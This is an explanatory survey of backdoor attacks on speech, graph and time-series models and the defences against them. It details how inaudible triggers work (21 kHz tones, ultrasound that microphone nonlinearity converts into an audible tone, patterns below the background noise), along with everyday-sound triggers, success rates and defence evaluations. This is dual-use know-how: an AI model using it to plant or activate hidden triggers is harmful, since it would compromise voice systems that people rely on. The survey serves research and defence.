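# Backdoors in speech, audio, graph and time-series models

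## Backdoors, and how models take in sound, graphs and sensor readings

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally unless its input contains a trigger, which is a feature the attacker chose. When the trigger is present, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. For example, a voice assistant with a backdoor could handle ordinary commands correctly but interpret any sentence as "unlock the door" when a particular faint tone plays in the background.

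The first demonstrations of backdoors, in 2017, involved image models. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a company which pays someone else to train its image classifier can receive one that does very well on the company's own tests but misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses. Researchers have since built backdoors into models that recognise words or voices, models of graphs (sets of linked items, such as the atoms of a molecule or the members of a social network) and models of time series (measurements in order of time, such as traffic counts). Research on defences has been slower to move beyond images. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that images were the most common test data, followed by text, with other kinds of data well behind.

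### Two goals in one training run

Training adjusts a model's parameters until a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers depart from the correct labels, is as small as possible over all the training examples. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the loss of a backdoored model f as two sums:

Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x̃), t)

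The first sum runs over the clean examples x with their true labels y. The second runs over the poisoned examples x̃, which contain the trigger, with the attacker's label t. A trainer who minimises the ordinary loss over a dataset containing poisoned examples minimises both sums without knowing it, so the attacker doesn't have to add the second sum to the training program. The two goals conflict less than one might expect because the clean examples lack the trigger, so the model can learn both the task and one exception to it. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, state the same objective for audio models and add the practical demands that the attack should need few poisoned recordings and that the trigger should go undetected by both people and detection software.

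In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) trained a network on 3,000 recordings of spoken digits, 300 for each digit, plus 300 more that contained a fixed noise pattern. They labelled each noisy recording one digit too high, so a noisy "three" was labelled as a four and a noisy "nine" as a zero. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, was therefore 300 out of 3,300, or about 9%. On a test set of 1,684 recordings, the network had a clean accuracy of 99%, which means it made about 17 mistakes on recordings without the noise. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that give the attacker's output, was 77%. If the noise were added to the whole test set, the network would classify roughly 1,300 recordings as the next digit up.

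Poisoning rates are hard to compare because papers divide by different totals. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) needed 250 poisoned pictures to make a model misclassify about 90% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 5,000 training pictures each, so 250 pictures are 5% of one class but 0.5% of the whole training set. Attack success rates also depend on which test inputs are counted. Guo and colleagues leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, because the model would assign them to that class without the trigger.

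Two more measures matter for sound. The false-positive rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that still activate the backdoor. It is important when the trigger can occur by accident, such as a dog barking. The word error rate, used for transcripts, is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off" and the transcript reads "turn lights on", there is one deletion and one substitution over four words, so the word error rate is 50%.

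### What the attacker can reach

The weakest attacker can only add examples to the training data. *SCR* (2026), a recent defence for image datasets, assumes a malicious contributor who can alter some pictures, and their labels if the attack requires it, but cannot influence the model or its training. Getting such data accepted may be easier than it sounds. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who releases poisoned data that raise a model's score on a public benchmark, which gives developers a reason to train on them.

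Anyone who checks the data can easily spot a recording of "no" labeled "yes". Some attackers therefore use a clean-label attack, in which they add the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

Someone who controls the training has far more freedom. Liu and colleagues let their attacker add any number of poisoned examples, change the training procedure and set the network's weights by hand. An attacker can also adjust the trigger and the model to suit each other. The customer sees only the finished model, as does anyone who downloads a model that an attacker trained and published on a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can share models.

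With either kind of access, someone must still present the trigger when the model is in use to activate the backdoor, and this can be the harder part. *Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who only poisons data but must later speak to the voice system from the same room, without any suspicious device. The attacker must first learn the room's size and wall materials and the system's position. An attacker who can send a sound file to an online service doesn't need to enter the room or know these details.

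Papers sort these positions into white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks, but inconsistently. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of audio backdoors, calls data poisoning a grey-box attack, while *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024), a survey, gives tampering with collected training data as an example of a black-box one. It is therefore safer to ask what the attacker tampers with than to rely on the label. It also helps to know whether a paper proposes an attack or a defence because, as Liu and colleagues point out, attack research is most convincing when it assumes a weak attacker, and defence research when it assumes a strong one.

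### From the air to the network

Speech reaches a model in stages, and a trigger has to survive all of them. The first is the room. Sound travels to the microphone directly and also by way of the walls, the furniture and the ceiling, so the microphone picks up the original together with many delayed, weaker copies. Chen and colleagues describe this with one equation:

recorded sound = h ∗ x + n

Here x is the sound at its source, n is background noise and h is the room impulse response, the pattern of echoes that the room adds between the source and the microphone. The sign ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up shifted and scaled copies of x. If the source produces the values 4, 2, 0, 0 and the room returns a single echo, half as strong and two steps late, then h is 1, 0, 0.5 and the microphone receives 4, 2, 2, 1 when there is no noise. Real rooms return many echoes, so h is much longer.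 At 16,000 values per second, half a second of reverberation makes h a list of 8,000 numbers.

This equation does not apply when an attacker feeds a file directly to the model, as most early audio attacks did. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers can rarely feed files to commercial devices, and that echo and noise distort a digital trigger until the backdoor no longer responds. High success rates on files are therefore weak evidence about attacks over the air, where a microphone records the trigger in a real space. However, some triggers have worked over the air. Wang and colleagues played samples with three kinds of trigger (a plain tone, an everyday sound and a room echo) through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded them on three phones. All three triggers worked every time against a speaker-recognition model, although the test used only ten samples for each combination of trigger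 and phone.

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Many speech datasets use 16,000 measurements a second, or 16 kHz, including two that recur in this field, LibriSpeech (audiobook readings) and Google Speech Commands (one-second clips of single words). A sampled signal can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so audio at 16 kHz keeps nothing above 8 kHz. Equipment normally filters out higher tones before sampling because they would otherwise appear as false lower ones. At a 16 kHz sampling rate, for example, a 10 kHz tone is indistinguishable from a 6 kHz tone. An ultrasonic trigger, which is too high for people to hear, therefore depends on the target system's sampling rate and recording hardware.

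Software then cuts the samples into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and computes how much energy each frequency has in each frame. Side by side, the frames form a spectrogram, a picture of the sound over time. A set of filters groups the frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which, like human hearing, separates low pitches more finely than high ones. A final transformation condenses each frame's bands into a short list of numbers, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. This turns one second of speech from 16,000 samples into about 98 short lists, which a neural network maps to a command, a speaker or a transcript.

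Condensing the sound into coefficients discards details such as phase, the exact alignment of the sound waves, so a trigger made purely of phase changes would have little effect on a model that receives only those coefficients. Developers also often add artificial echoes and noise to their training recordings, a step called data augmentation, so that the model works in rooms where no training audio was recorded.

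### One step of message passing

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. Each node has features, a list of numbers that might describe an atom's type or the age of a bank account. A graph neural network works by message passing: it repeatedly combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. Yang and colleagues write one step as

new h(v) = σ(W · φ(h(v), {h(u) : u is a neighbour of v}))

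where h(v) is the current list of numbers for node v, φ is a way of combining lists such as taking their average, W holds the weights that the network learns, and σ is a simple non-linear function.

Suppose a graph has four nodes, A, B, C and D, each holding one number. Edges join A, B and C in a triangle, and a fourth edge joins C to D. Let φ be the average of a node's number and its neighbours' numbers, and let W and σ change nothing. If A, B and C start with 1, 2 and 3, then after one step A holds their average, which is 2.

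| Node | Neighbours | Start | After one step | After two steps | After two steps, with a new node E (value 20) joined to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 1 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| B | A, C | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| C | A, B, D | 3 | 4 | 3.63 | 4.75 |
| D | C | 10 | 6.5 | 5.25 | 10 |

The last column shows the effect of an attacker adding node E. The value at D nearly doubles and the value at C rises, but A and B stay the same because they are three edges away from E and the network has taken only two steps. In general, a node's influence can travel only one edge per layer of the network. A subgraph trigger is a small set of nodes and edges whose presence activates a backdoor. E is the smallest possible example, but attackers more often use several nodes.

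After the final step, the network can classify each node (is this account fraudulent?), classify an edge, or merge all the nodes into one summary and classify the whole graph (is this molecule toxic?). A trigger for a node classifier has to be close to the node the attacker is targeting, but a trigger for a whole-graph classifier can in principle go anywhere, because every node feeds into the summary.

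### Readings over time

Many time series are multivariate, meaning that they record several quantities at once. Here two road sensors count vehicles every five minutes:

| Time | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 40 | 31 |
| 08:05 | 44 | 33 |
| 08:10 | 52 | 38 |
| 08:15 | 61 | 47 |
| 08:20 | 66 | 55 |

A classification model might take the first three rows and return one label, such as "rush hour". A forecasting model takes the same three rows and predicts the next two. The number of future steps it predicts is called its forecast horizon, which here is two. To get more training examples, developers slide this window down the table one row at a time.

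Backdoors in time-series classifiers work much as they do in image classifiers. The attacker disturbs the readings and gives them a false label. Forecasting has no label to falsify, so *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) writes the trigger into one stretch of the training series and the desired false future into the rows directly after it, and the model learns that the second follows the first. Success is then a matter of degree, and the paper measures how far the forecast is from the attacker's pattern. An attacker who falsifies readings as they come in also has less information to work with. They must choose the false value for 08:10 using data from no later than 08:05, whereas an attacker with a photograph can look at the whole picture first.

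### Who could notice

Researchers who design attacks usually want a trigger that nobody notices, but who could notice it depends on the data. For sound, they can play clean and triggered recordings to listeners and ask which ones seem odd. It is less clear whether anyone would listen outside the laboratory. Google Speech Commands contains about 105,000 one-second clips, which would take about 29 hours to hear once. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that models in use mostly run without a human watching, so a visible trigger is often no disadvantage to the attacker. However, people may notice a trigger played through a loudspeaker in an occupied room.

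Few people could spot three wrong values in a column of traffic counts. Lin and colleagues consider human judgement unreliable for such data and test their triggers with anomaly detectors, which flag values unlike the rest of the series. Graphs need similar checks, such as how many edges each node has or whether connected nodes have similar features (a tendency called homophily). Yang and colleagues note that a trigger with a fixed pattern, such as a group of nodes all joined to one another, is comparatively easy to detect and filter out. A trigger that passes one statistical test may fail another, so it is hard to interpret a claim that a trigger is "unnoticeable" unless the test is named.

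An input that looks clean can also leave obvious traces inside the model. Abad and colleagues cite the image attack WaNet, which hides well in the picture but not in the network's internal features, and Adap-Blend, which does the opposite. Only 9 of the 183 papers they reviewed reported measuring how well the attacks were hidden.

### Where defences act

A defender can screen the training data, repair the finished model, or test inputs as they arrive. Screening requires access to the training data, so someone who has only downloaded the model cannot do it.

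Two standard screening methods train a network on the suspect data and then examine how it represents each example internally. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reason that a network may give a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons, and that the difference should show in the activations, the outputs of the network's neurons. Their method compresses the activations of the last hidden layer and splits the examples of each label into two clusters. Clean classes split roughly in half. In a class with 10% poison, one cluster holds about 10% of the examples, and its small size marks it as suspect. In their tests, the clustering separated more than 99% of the poisoned examples from the legitimate ones. The size comparison fails if the attacker can poison half a class,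 but the method needs no trusted data, whereas *SCR* assumes a small set of examples known to be clean.

The other method, spectral signatures, comes from Tran and colleagues. For each label it finds the direction v in which the internal representations vary most, and gives every example the score

((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x) is the representation of the example and R̄ is the average for that label. The defender removes the highest scorers, one and a half times as many as the most poisoned examples expected, and trains again from scratch. The theory behind it shows where it should struggle. It guarantees a separation if the squared distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation is at least 6σ²/ε, with σ² a bound on the spread within each group and ε the poisoned share of the class. The fewer the poisoned examples, the further out they have to lie. In the original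 tests the method cut errors on triggered pictures to within one percentage point of a clean network's. Abad and colleagues, who tried it on more attacks and datasets, found that it often preserved accuracy but left the backdoor working.

Anyone with a backdoored model's weights and some clean data can try to repair it, and nearly 60% of the defences in the review by Abad and colleagues act on a model after training. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on clean examples. On the spoken-digit network of Liu and colleagues, it lowered the attack success rate only from 77% to 43.5%, because the neurons that respond to the trigger are mostly inactive on clean inputs and so clean training barely changes them. Pruning, which deletes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, reduced the success rate to 13%, while accuracy fell by about four points. But an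 attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons that the model uses for clean inputs, and then pruning lowers accuracy by 55 points for the same protection. Fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it, reduced the success rate to 2% for the ordinary attack and 0% for the pruning-aware one, with almost no loss of accuracy. These networks were small, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out a backdoor that survives fine-pruning.

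Input tests need neither the data nor the weights. The best-known is STRIP, by Gao and colleagues, which blends each incoming picture with several others and checks how much the predictions vary. If a handwritten 8 is blended with a 5, a 3 and a 0, a normal model gives varying answers. If the 8 contains the trigger, a backdoored model predicts the attacker's digit for every blend. STRIP measures the uncertainty of the predictions as entropy and flags inputs whose entropy is suspiciously low. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to speech commands. With the threshold set to reject 3% of clean recordings by mistake, the test missed 3.55% of the triggered ones.

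That result depends on triggers that survive blending. Wang and colleagues tested STRIP against seven audio attacks. They scored it by how often it rated a random triggered recording as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. STRIP scored 99.97% for a plain tone but only 76% for a room echo, which changes the whole recording instead of adding a sound to it. Other tests designed for images did worse. SCALE-UP, which makes the input stronger and checks whether the prediction holds, scored 50%. Audio software often evens out the volume of each recording first, which cancels the change. *SpeechGuard* (2026) likewise describes a gap in defences for speech recognition.

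A cruder defense is to filter every input, for example by removing high frequencies or resampling, to destroy any trigger without first checking for one. Guo and colleagues warn that the filtering must not degrade inputs enough to reduce normal accuracy. Wang and colleagues use similar distortions in a detector called STEP. Like STRIP, it mixes other speech into a recording and checks whether the prediction is too stable. It also applies mild noise, echo or filtering that should not change what was said, and checks whether the prediction is too fragile. The two checks together averaged 97.9% over the seven attacks and reached 95.7% on the room echo. STEP needs 26 extra queries per recording, and the attacks it faced had poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker would risk.

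## Sounds people cannot hear as triggers

Researchers have tried three kinds of sound to keep people in a room from noticing a trigger played aloud. The first is a tone above the range of human hearing, which ends at about 20 kHz. The second is ultrasound that becomes a lower sound only inside the microphone. The third is an ordinary sound so faint that background noise covers it.

### A 21 kHz tone

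Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Can You Hear It?*, tested a 21 kHz pure tone as a trigger. They added it to clips from Google Speech Commands and relabelled those clips "off" in a ten-word version of the dataset, or "on" in a 30-word version. The original clips were sampled at 16 kHz and contain no frequencies above 8 kHz, so the researchers first converted the whole dataset to 44.1 kHz, a rate high enough to capture the tone.

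This conversion probably made the attack easier. Upsampling computes extra samples between the existing ones, but it can't restore sounds missing from the original recording. The clean clips were therefore almost silent above 8 kHz, and the tone was almost the only sound in that range in the poisoned clips. Recordings made at 44.1 kHz contain some noise there, so a model trained on them might need more poisoned examples.

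The experiments used three networks. Two were convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in the grid of coefficients, and had about 285,000 and 6 million parameters. The third was an LSTM, which processes the frames in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. It had an attention layer, which gives more weight to the moments that matter most for the answer.

With 200 poisoned clips, a tone of only 20 milliseconds triggered the backdoor in both convolutional networks almost every time. This made different tones hard to compare, so Koffas and colleagues reduced the number to between 20 and 80. Eighty clips were 0.59% of the training examples in the ten-word version and 0.21% in the 30-word version. In the 30-word version, the smaller network's clean accuracy stayed at about 87.5%. The larger network's clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.5%, though it varied widely between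 runs. The attack success rates include test clips that already contained the target word.

The attack's success rate rose roughly in line with the tone's duration until it neared its ceiling. Tones of a quarter of a second or more achieved high success rates with just 20 poisoned clips, and their position in the clip made little difference. Position mattered more for tones of 20 to 80 milliseconds. For the smaller convolutional network, the middle of the clip was the worst place because the tone overlapped with the spoken word there. For the LSTM, a tone at the end worked best.

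Splitting a short tone into five pieces and spreading them over the clip often helped the attack, because the pieces touch more of the clip's overlapping frames. A single 20-millisecond tone touches four or five of the roughly 98 frames, while five 4-millisecond pieces touch about 14 in total. Splitting clearly helped in the smaller convolutional network and the LSTM, but in the larger convolutional network it helped only with the shortest tone.

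The LSTM was the hardest to backdoor, even with up to 160 poisoned clips. Koffas and colleagues found that its attention layer still gave no special weight to a 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the clip after training with 200 poisoned clips.

Koffas and colleagues tested the attack over the air by putting the smaller convolutional network into an Android app that recognises ten words and playing a one-second tone near the phone. With a laptop's speakers, the attack success rate was high only when the phone was right next to them. With inexpensive home-cinema speakers, it was above 80% at distances of up to one metre. They also tested 1.5 metres and mention activations within that range, but the success rate was high only up to one metre.

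Those results also required silence, because the tone was too weak to override speech. The attacker could therefore make the app register a command that nobody had given, but could not reliably change a spoken command.

Koffas and colleagues concede a more basic limit, that a system sampling at less than 42 kHz cannot capture a 21 kHz tone. Speech recognisers usually use 16 kHz, although some public transcription services accept higher rates. The limit also applies to training data, so someone who contributes a few clips to a 16 kHz dataset can't put a 21 kHz tone in them. They would have to convert the entire dataset to a higher sampling rate, which requires much more access than the attack otherwise assumes.

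Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, also object that an attacker may not be able to time the tone to match the start of a recording. This matters mainly for short tones, because an attacker can leave a long one playing without anyone hearing it. Yun and colleagues nevertheless chose audible everyday sounds, such as sirens and barking dogs, for their own attack.

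### Ultrasound that the microphone converts

Ultrasound can get around the sampling limit because microphones distort it. *BackDoor* (Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury, 2017) showed that two tones far above the range of hearing can leave an audible tone in a recording. The "backdoor" in the title is a way into the microphone, and the work involved no poisoned models.

Inside a microphone, the signal passes through a diaphragm and an amplifier before it reaches the filter that removes high frequencies. Suppose a 40 kHz tone and a 50 kHz tone arrive together. With time t in milliseconds, a = 2π · 40t and b = 2π · 50t, the incoming sound is

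S = sin a + sin b

An ideal diaphragm and amplifier would only scale this to A₁S. Real ones are nonlinear at such high frequencies, and to a good approximation they produce

A₁S + A₂S²

The squared term creates new frequencies. Multiplying it out gives

S² = sin²a + sin²b + 2 sin a sin b

and standard trigonometric identities turn this into

S² = 1 − ½ cos 2a − ½ cos 2b − cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)

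| Part of the signal | Frequency | After a 24 kHz low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|
| The original tones, a and b | 40 and 50 kHz | Removed |
| Doubled tones, 2a and 2b | 80 and 100 kHz | Removed |
| Sum, a + b | 90 kHz | Removed |
| Difference, a − b | 10 kHz | Recorded |

The filter can't prevent this because the new tone appears before the signal reaches the filter. The 10 kHz tone is then recorded like any other sound. A speech model that takes audio sampled at 16 kHz would still miss it, since that audio only covers frequencies up to 8 kHz, but an attacker can produce a lower tone by choosing two that are closer together. Roy and colleagues played 45 and 50 kHz tones and found a clear 5 kHz tone in recordings from phones, a laptop, a smartwatch, a camera and hearing aids.

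Loudspeakers are also nonlinear, so a single speaker playing both tones would itself produce an audible difference tone. Roy and colleagues therefore used separate ultrasonic speakers, so that the tones mixed only inside the microphone. They played 100 different sounds to seven people, none of whom heard anything. Range depends on power. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), a survey of ways to feed false signals to sensors, a 2-watt source worked at up to 1.5 metres and a 6-watt array of speakers at up to 7.6 metres.

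The same effect can carry a more complex sound m, such as speech. The attacker makes the strength of one ultrasonic tone follow m, so that the transmitted signal is (1 + m) cos c, where c is the phase of the ultrasonic tone. After squaring and filtering, what remains is proportional to

½ + m + ½m²

The middle term is the intended sound and the last is distortion. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) studied this channel in attacks on unmodified speech recognisers. The best ultrasonic frequency ranged from 24.7 to 27.7 kHz across the four phones they tested, and suitable transducers cost as little as $0.14 each.

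In their tests, a person's voice also interfered with the hidden commands. The recogniser got 10.8% of the commands' characters wrong when they played alone and 96% wrong when someone's speech played at the same time, even after the researchers increased the ultrasound's power. Li and colleagues then optimised the hidden sounds to work alongside speech and reached distances of up to ten metres.

The Silent Manipulator attack, which Wen and colleagues describe as grey-box, activates a backdoor by using microphone nonlinearity to inject an inaudible ultrasonic trigger into speech samples. Such a trigger could be much simpler than a hidden command, because the model only has to recognise a pattern from its training data rather than transcribe a sentence. It might also survive more distortion, although the results for hidden commands do not establish how well it would work while someone is speaking.

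Nobody in the room hears the ultrasound, but the conversion produces a sound in the audible range on the recording. Someone who plays back poisoned training clips made this way might hear it, unless it is very quiet.

Ultrasound can also interfere with the creation of a user's voice profile in speaker recognition systems (Li, Ze et al., 2023, *Enrollment-stage Backdoor Attacks on Speaker Recognition Systems via Adversarial Ultrasound*).

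### A pattern below the background noise

*Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a trigger that ordinary loudspeakers can play. The trigger stays within the 0 to 8 kHz range that speech models normally use, but is weaker than the background noise. The difficulty is finding a sound this faint that a model can still learn.

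Their method treats a spectrogram as a picture and applies a Fourier transform along its rows and columns. This describes the picture as a sum of striped patterns:

F(u, v) = Σ S(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/W + vy/H))

S(x, y) is the value of the spectrogram at time x and frequency y, and W and H are its width and height. The size of F(u, v) measures how strongly the spectrogram contains stripes that repeat u times across it and v times up it. For example, a noise that pulses four times in a one-second clip forms four vertical bands, which give a large value at u = 4, v = 0. A steady hum with evenly spaced overtones forms horizontal bands, which give large values along the v axis. A "high-frequency" component here is a pattern of fine stripes and need not sound high-pitched.

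A one-second clip gave a spectrogram of 124 by 129 values, and so about 16,000 of these components. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues kept only the highest 0.5% of them. The peak loudness of the resulting audio fell by more than 90%, but a network still recognised 46% of clips in a ten-word task, compared with 89% when all the components were kept and 10% by guessing. Patterns with very little sound energy can therefore carry information that a model can use.

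To choose components for the trigger, the researchers first train a clean model of their own. They add one striped pattern at a time to the spectrograms of many clips and measure how much the model's output scores change. The average change for the pattern at position (j, k) is

H(j, k) = average of ‖Z(M) − Z(M + r · s · U(j, k))‖

where M is the spectrogram's magnitude, U(j, k) is the striped pattern, s is its strength, r is randomly +1 or −1, and Z gives the model's scores. Together these averages form a sensitivity map. The trigger combines the patterns to which the model is most sensitive, about 5% of them, and the researchers convert the result back into sound and reduce its strength until they judge it inaudible.

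The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's model to make this map. When Zhang and colleagues built maps with one type of network and attacked another, the attack success rate was at least 93% for spoken words and 82% for speaker recognition. The trigger also doesn't need precise timing. During poisoning, the researchers shift it by a random amount in each clip, so the model learns to respond wherever it falls and the attacker can play it in a loop.

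When the researchers fed files directly to six models, the attack success rate was at least 98.2% and clean accuracy fell by at most about 1.7 percentage points. They poisoned 5% of the training data for these results, though the paper says about 2% can be enough.

The outcome of over-the-air tests depended on who was speaking. In one test, Zhang and colleagues mixed the trigger into 200 recorded commands and played them through a loudspeaker in two offices and an apartment. In another, three people spoke commands in one of the offices while a loudspeaker played the trigger. Distances ranged from one to two metres. Adding simulated room echoes during training made a large difference.

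| Test over the air | Attacker only poisons data | Attacker controls training |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands, no simulated echoes in training | 41–49.5% | 63–75.5% |
| Recorded commands, with simulated echoes | 80.5–90.5% | 84–93% |
| Live speech, no simulated echoes in training | 35–41% | 40.5–44% |
| Live speech, with simulated echoes | 65.5–72% | 73–76% |

The paper's headline success rate of 81.0% for physical attacks therefore applies to recorded commands, not live speech. Playing a recorded command makes an audible sound even if the trigger in it is inaudible. Live speech is the more relevant test of an attack on an unsuspecting user, and the best result there was 76%. When the attacker controlled training, white noise at 55 decibels lowered success against live speech only moderately, to between 63% and 67%.

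Zhang and colleagues give less direct evidence than Roy and colleagues that people can't hear the trigger. They infer it from a signal-to-noise ratio in which the trigger is the signal and the background is the noise. The highest ratio they report is −3.54 decibels, at which the trigger had about 44% of the noise's power. Most ratios were much lower, and the attacker who controlled training achieved the lowest. But the ear can sometimes pick out a sound weaker than the total background noise, particularly if the two have different pitches. A listening test would strengthen the claim, ideally one in which people also hear the poisoned training clips through headphones.

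*Bloodroot* (2025) triggers the backdoor with an audio watermark, a faint signal that marks where a recording came from. Watermarks suit an attacker because a useful one is hard to hear and hard to remove. Wen and colleagues describe a related approach that hides information inside an audio file and uses that information as the trigger.

### Equipment and defences

The attacks differ in the equipment they need and in how they respond to a low-pass filter, which removes everything above a chosen frequency.

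| Trigger | Playback equipment | Recording requirement | Effect of a low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 kHz tone | Laptop or home-cinema speakers | Sampling above 42 kHz | Removes the tone if the cut-off is below 21 kHz |
| Ultrasound converted by the microphone | Ultrasonic speakers | A nonlinear microphone, and sampling at more than twice the difference frequency | Comes too late, unless the cut-off is below the difference frequency |
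| Pattern below the noise | Ordinary loudspeaker | Ordinary 16 kHz audio | Removes only the part above the cut-off |

Koffas and colleagues proposed low-pass filtering as a defence against their attack but did not test it. They note that a software filter takes processing time and that a hardware filter may not suit devices that also analyse music. For speech alone, properly resampling the audio to 16 kHz would be enough.

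Filtering is much less useful against triggers that share the frequency range of speech. *Ouroboros* (2026) tested several filters on a backdoor in a speech-enhancement model, which cleans up noisy recordings. The backdoor's trigger was clean audio. A low-pass filter left the attack success rate at 99.88% and lowered a standard measure of speech quality by 15%. A Wiener filter, which estimates the noise and suppresses it, reduced the success rate to 44% and lowered quality by 4%. The attack differs from the one by Zhang and colleagues, but in both cases a low-pass filter can't remove a trigger in the speech range without removing speech as well.

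Zhang and colleagues tried other kinds of audio processing. Reducing the recordings from 16 to 8 bits per sample lowered the attack success rate only from 98.9% to 98.1%. A median filter, which replaces each sample with the middle value among its neighbours, left the success rate at 96.75% or higher.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three defences from image research. For each possible label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest input change that makes a model give that label, and it flags any label that needs an unusually small change. It missed the backdoor, with anomaly scores of 1.40 and 1.59, below the threshold of 2. STRIP, which blends inputs, gave similar results for clean and triggered recordings. With pruning, they found no setting that removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy. The pruning result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they describe removing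 the most active neurons first, whereas the original fine-pruning method starts with the least active.

Koffas and colleagues suggest that STRIP may do better against the 21 kHz tone because the same tone works with any spoken word. Wang and colleagues measured a near-perfect score for STRIP against a plain tone, which supports this, though they describe such tones as often audible. *SpeechGuard* lists an "ultrasonic pulse" among its triggers but sets it at 6 kHz, well within human hearing, so its results are weak evidence about real ultrasound.

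Defenders can also interfere with ultrasound before it reaches the microphone. *SUAD* (2025) studies an attack in which a transmitter hidden under a table sends inaudible commands through the tabletop to a voice assistant. Its defence plays another inaudible signal that disrupts the commands. The paper studies hidden commands rather than backdoor triggers, but an ultrasonic trigger would take a similar path into the microphone.

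Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two defences against triggers below the noise. One is to train several models on different datasets and combine their predictions by voting, since an attacker is unlikely to have poisoned most of the datasets. The other is to group training clips by their acoustic features and look for clips whose labels don't match their group. This check would find no mismatch in a clean-label attack, because the poisoned clips keep their correct labels.

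## Everyday sounds as triggers

A trigger can be audible if people have no reason to pay attention to it. An ordinary loudspeaker can play birdsong, footsteps, a siren or a barking dog, and someone who hears the sound will probably forget it at once. These sounds also lie within the frequency range that speech models use, so they are not affected by the sampling limit that rules out a 21 kHz tone on most systems.

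In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) compared everyday sounds with a 21 kHz tone as triggers on the same data. They mixed rain, a whistle or a bird call into 5% of the clips in a ten-word version of Google Speech Commands and gave those clips the attacker's label. All three sounds had an attack success rate of at least 96% on both a convolutional network and an LSTM. The tone, which was too high for the data's sampling rate, succeeded 15% of the time on the convolutional network and 2% on the LSTM. Rain still succeeded more than 90% of the time when it lasted a tenth of a second, and more than 85% at a tenth of its original strength. A clean-label version of the attack needed about 1,000 poisoned clips to pass 90% on the convolutional network, and more on the LSTM.

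### When the attacker cannot choose the moment

Xin and colleagues added the trigger at the start of each clip. An attacker who edits the file can place a bark exactly there, but one who plays the bark aloud near a person doesn't know when that person will start talking or when the device will start recording. In a one-second clip of 16,000 samples, a half-second sound can start at any of 8,001 points. A steady sound avoids this problem because it can play throughout. In one test, Xin and colleagues recorded people speaking while cicadas sang and used the recordings as the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate stayed high.

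When a trigger sound is short, its position in the training clips strongly affects how well the attack works. In *FlowMur*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the whistle attack in its clean-label form. When the whistle had a fixed position during training, the attack success rate was 36% on one-second commands and 9% on commands lasting two to four seconds. When its position varied at random, the rates rose to 57% and 44%. The difference between fixed and random positions shrank as the whistle approached the length of the clip, because there was little room to move it.

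Shi, Zhang and colleagues had addressed this problem a year earlier in *Audio-Domain Position-Independent Backdoor Attack via Unnoticeable Triggers* (2022). Their triggers last less than a second and imitate sounds such as birdsong or footsteps. Each trigger moves to a new random position with each pass through the training data, so the model learns to recognize the sound regardless of where it occurs in a recording. The researchers also simulated the distortion between loudspeaker and microphone, including the room's echoes. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a study of backdoors in audio models, the attack was highly successful against both command recognition and speaker recognition. Other researchers have since repeated it in real rooms, as the next section describes.

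Shi and colleagues adjust the trigger and the model in response to each other during training, so their attacker must have the victim's model and be able to change the whole training set. Lan and colleagues also point out that people can hear these triggers, and that Shi and colleagues did not ask listeners whether the sounds seemed suspicious.

The attacker also can't fully control how loud the trigger is relative to the speech, because that depends on the distance to the microphone and on how loudly the person speaks. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), which uses the clicks of pens, keyboards and computer mice, therefore varies the click during training from about half to about twice the energy of the speech. Its tests added the clicks to audio files, so they show that the attack tolerates changes in volume but not that it would work in a real room.

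### FlowMur and its listeners

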